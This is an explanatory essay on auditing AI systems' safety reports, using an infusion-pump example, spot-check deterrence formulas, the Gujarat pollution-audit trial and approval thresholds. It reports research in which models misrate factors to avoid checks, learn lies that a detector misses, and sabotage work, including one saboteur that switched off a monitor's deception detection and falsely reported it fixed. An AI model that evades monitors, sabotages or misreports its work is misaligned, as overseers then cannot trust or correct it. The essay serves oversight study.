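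The overseer should draw the sample after the report is final, by a method the system can't predict. Focusing on weaknesses that the system has admitted can backfire, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. They studied reports in which a model rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of a question influenced its answer. To check a rating, a tester alters that part three times and counts how often the answer changes. The result can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so a model that truthfully reports an influence of 0.5 loses points whenever somebody checks. If testers mostly check the parts that the model rates as important, the model can avoid losing points by rating those parts as unimportant.

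A simulated agent that always maximised its score did this for 37% of the parts. When the testers spread a tenth of their checks evenly, regardless of what the report said, the agent was truthful about 98% of the time. Real language models followed the same incentives when Zhang and colleagues spelled out the payoffs, but much less often when the models had to work out the payoffs themselves. The head of safety can take this precaution without adding any checks, by moving some of them from admitted weaknesses to claims drawn at random.

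### Making false claims unprofitable

Spot checks can also deter. As with a grader that penalises false claims in training, lying stops paying once the chance of exposure is high enough. If a false claim earns the claimant G when it gets through and costs L when a check exposes it, the chance of exposure, p, has to be greater than

G/(G + L)

For example, the company that supplies the AI system might earn $1 million from the pump contract and forfeit $4 million if caught making a false claim. It would then break even on a false claim if the chance of exposure were 20%, which is roughly the chance that any given claim is checked when the overseer checks 59 out of 300.

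*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) adds the cost of preparing the report. Faking a test is usually cheaper than running it. If faking saves the supplier half a million dollars, the break-even chance rises from 20% to 30%. The inequality printed in the paper reverses the two costs. If nobody could expose a false claim, p is zero and no penalty deters it.

#### What a penalty means for a machine

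An AI system, unlike its supplier, has no money to lose, so a penalty for it has to take another form. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having an incentive towards a behaviour if the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model has feelings or plans. By that definition, a penalty is a training signal that makes a behaviour less likely, and it works only if somebody trains the model on it. If the pump firm rents a finished model and catches it in a false report, the model remains just as likely to write another. The firm therefore has to penalise the supplier, which can retrain the model.

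The formula suggests that an overseer could save time by checking rarely and punishing heavily. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, tested this in training. An automated grader that was easy to fool scored a small model's answers. Now and then, a better grader replaced that score with its own and deducted a fine if the first score had been far too generous. The researchers varied how often this happened but kept the frequency multiplied by the size of the fine constant. Two AI judges then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before this training:

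| Share of answers checked | Relative size of fine | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent checks with mild penalties worked clearly better than rare checks with severe ones, which hardly helped. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a few very large penalties make training erratic. Each random check improved the answers about as much as a check aimed at a suspicious answer. The aimed checks may also have taught the model to stay just below the threshold of suspicion, though the evidence for this is weak. The experiment measured answer quality in a model with under two billion parameters, so it is only indirect evidence about honesty in large models.

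A penalty for false claims does not prevent a report from leaving claims out. In the same project, models trained with one grader learned not to answer between 67% and 98% of simple factual questions, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. A pump report could likewise describe how to test the alarm without saying whether it works. The head of safety should list in advance the claims the report must make, and treat a missing one as a failure.

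Heavier penalties can also weaken the checking. Agarwal and colleagues model a checker that gains r for each falsehood it catches, pays c for each check, and loses f for each false alarm. At the balance point, the share of honest answers is

(r − c)/(r + f)

The penalty for lying doesn't appear in this formula, and a heavier one only lets the checker look less often. If the checker gains 10 for catching a false answer, loses 1 for each check and loses nothing for a false alarm, the balance is at 90% honesty, because checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than one answer in ten is false. This balance isn't stable, so the researchers kept adjusting the rewards as they trained a small programming model and its checker. The adjustments cut confident wrong answers by up to 52%. A busy head of safety is also tempted to stop checking after months of clean results, which is a good reason to fix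 the rate of checks in advance.

#### Learning to hide

A model can reduce its penalties by lying less or by telling only lies its grader misses, and training may reward either. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested which happens, using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. The scoring scheme gave 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 for the truth, and −1 for a lie it caught.

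An undetected lie scored 1 point more than the truth, and a detected lie scored 2 points less. Under the deterrence formula, honesty should have scored better on average once the detector caught more than a third of lies. But when the model learned by trying out its own answers, it ended up lying more than 85% of the time if the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. The formula uses a fixed chance of detection, but the model learned to tell the kinds of lie that the detector missed.

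With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the model lied in 8% of its answers. Training on ready-made pairs of answers, which gives a model less room to experiment, also held the rate of lying below 25% with realistic detectors. Keeping the model close to an honest original did the same, at least when that constraint was strong. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave don't know whether larger ones would behave the same way.

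One recommendation is to keep some monitoring out of the training process. If the pump's supplier retrains its model on every false claim the head of safety finds, and she finds none in her next sample, the model may have become honest or may have learned what she looks for. To tell the difference, she needs a check whose results she never shares with the supplier.

### Planted faults

An overseer who relies on a checker, whether a person or another AI system, needs to know how many faults it misses. She can find out with *planted faults*, flaws that she or a colleague inserts on purpose. Suppose an engineer puts 20 faults into a copy of the pump's code and gives her a sealed list of them. If the checker finds 16, it catches about 80%. If it also reports 8 genuine faults, the code probably had about 10, so about two remain undetected.

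The estimate is rough, since finding 16 out of 20 planted faults is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 56% to 94%, and even finding all 20 is consistent with a miss rate as high as 14%. It also assumes that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic because people plant the faults they can think of. She should include some sound code as well, since a checker that flags everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The copy with the planted faults must never go into a pump.

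Anthropic has planted whole models for an auditor to find. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's own work, but did not train them to evade an audit. In one test, a saboteur assigned to repair a crashing safety monitor switched off the parts that detected deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. The researchers mixed the three saboteurs with two harmless models and ran a light version of the audit that Anthropic carries out before it releases a model. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor had two hours to work out which models were the saboteurs.

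The auditor identified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each harmless model. The automated agent's summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent had nearly always marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but their scores were lost when it averaged them with thousands of others. The auditor found these conversations by reading the ones with the worst scores. An overseer with two hours should also start with the most alarming individual results instead of the summary.

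The audit would probably do worse against a saboteur that hid its intentions, recognised the test, or made only mistakes that looked honest. But the experiment also made the task harder in one way, because its harmless models were more erratic than the Claude models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated agent would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

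### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on correcting interested checkers concerns people. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. The others got a new one with four changes:

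1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost of the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats more closely earned more.

Under the old system, factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors had evidently not taken all the readings. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

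Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a factory met the standard. The new system cut that by 80%, to about 5%. Firms that audited factories under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and her colleagues belong, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, and truthful reports changed a factory's behaviour only when they had consequences for it.

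Duflo and colleagues can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory in the new system got all of them. They think the changes depended on one another. Higher pay without repeat readings, for example, might have given auditors more money for the same false reports. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, and software now picks the auditor.

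#### What carries over to AI checkers

Of the measures used in Gujarat, repeat readings carry over best to an AI checker. The pump firm can have a technician recheck a random fifth of the AI's verdicts by testing a real pump. Auditors in Gujarat changed their behavior when their readings might be repeated, but a finished model will go on checking as it did before. The repeat checks therefore mainly measure the AI's accuracy, which helps the head of safety decide whether to replace it.

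Assigning the checker at random also helps, provided that the team whose design is under review can't influence the choice. It helps little if the candidates are all copies of one model, since they share the same blind spots. Central pay is harder to apply, because an AI checker collects no fee, but the checker's training shouldn't have rewarded it for approving designs. The safety department should pay for the checking, so that a project can't save money by choosing a superficial check.

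All of this depended on instruments that could measure the smoke. A technician can test whether an alarm sounds, but nobody has an instrument that measures whether an AI model will deceive its users next year. For claims like that, the Gujarat reforms can make a checker less biased, but its conclusions can still be wrong.

### Deciding while still in doubt

The checks will often leave the head of safety unsure. The system and its supplier should then have to prove that the design is safe, because they can produce evidence about it with much less effort than she can. If doubt counted in the design's favour, a vague report would also help it more than a clear one. She will, however, reject some sound designs because their makers documented them badly.

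How much proof to demand depends on the harm that a wrong verdict would do. Let H be the extra harm from approving an unsafe design, and B the benefit lost by refusing a safe one. Approval does more good than harm on average when the probability that the design is safe exceeds

H/(H + B)

Suppose current pumps seriously harm 10 patients per 100,000 infusions. The new pump would harm 2 if it is safe and 40 if it isn't, so H is 30, B is 8, and the bar is 79%. If an unsafe pump would harm 400, the bar rises to 98%. A report that leaves her 96% confident is good enough in the first case but not in the second. If she can't put a limit on H, as with a design that might do irreversible damage on a large scale, the bar is so close to certainty that a self-report can't reach it.

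**Staged release** lets her gather evidence while little is at risk. Suppose the pump has a fault that appears once in 1,000 infusions. If a single ward gives 25 infusions a day with a nurse watching each pump, the fault has a 95% chance of appearing within 120 days. If a hundred hospitals each gave 500 a day from the start, the pump would fail about 50 times on the first day. She should write down beforehand which results would halt the release. DeepMind's safety case failed to specify beforehand which results would count against its own argument. Staged release won't reveal a fault that takes years to develop, or an AI model that behaves well until it has wide access.

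She should also keep each step **reversible**. The hospital can store its old pumps for a year and practise switching back to them, and the control for switching back shouldn't run on software the AI system wrote. This only helps if somebody notices the failure, and some effects are permanent. The hospital can't take back a drug that has already entered a patient's vein, and withdrawing an AI model doesn't undo the influence its reports have already had on its successor's training.

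### When to refuse

Sometimes she has no check that would turn out differently for a safe design and an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and her confidence stays where it was before she read the report. If that is below the bar, she should refuse, however good the explanation is. (If it is already above the bar, as it may be for a new colour scheme on the display, she doesn't need the report.)

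Refusing can do harm even when it is the better choice on average. Suppose the overseer is 75% confident that the new pump is safer, but needs to be 79% confident to approve it. Three times in four, her refusal will keep a safer pump off the ward, and 8 more patients per 100,000 infusions will suffer serious harm as a result. A competitor with a less careful overseer may also sell its pump first. Engineers who expect a refusal may describe a major change as minor to avoid review.

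An overseer who turns down a pump she can't check can reduce the loss by telling the designers which evidence would change her mind. They might come back with a simpler pump that has a proof of its dose limit and an alarm that a technician can test in an afternoon. The new pump may be slightly worse than the one she turned down, but she will be able to check it.
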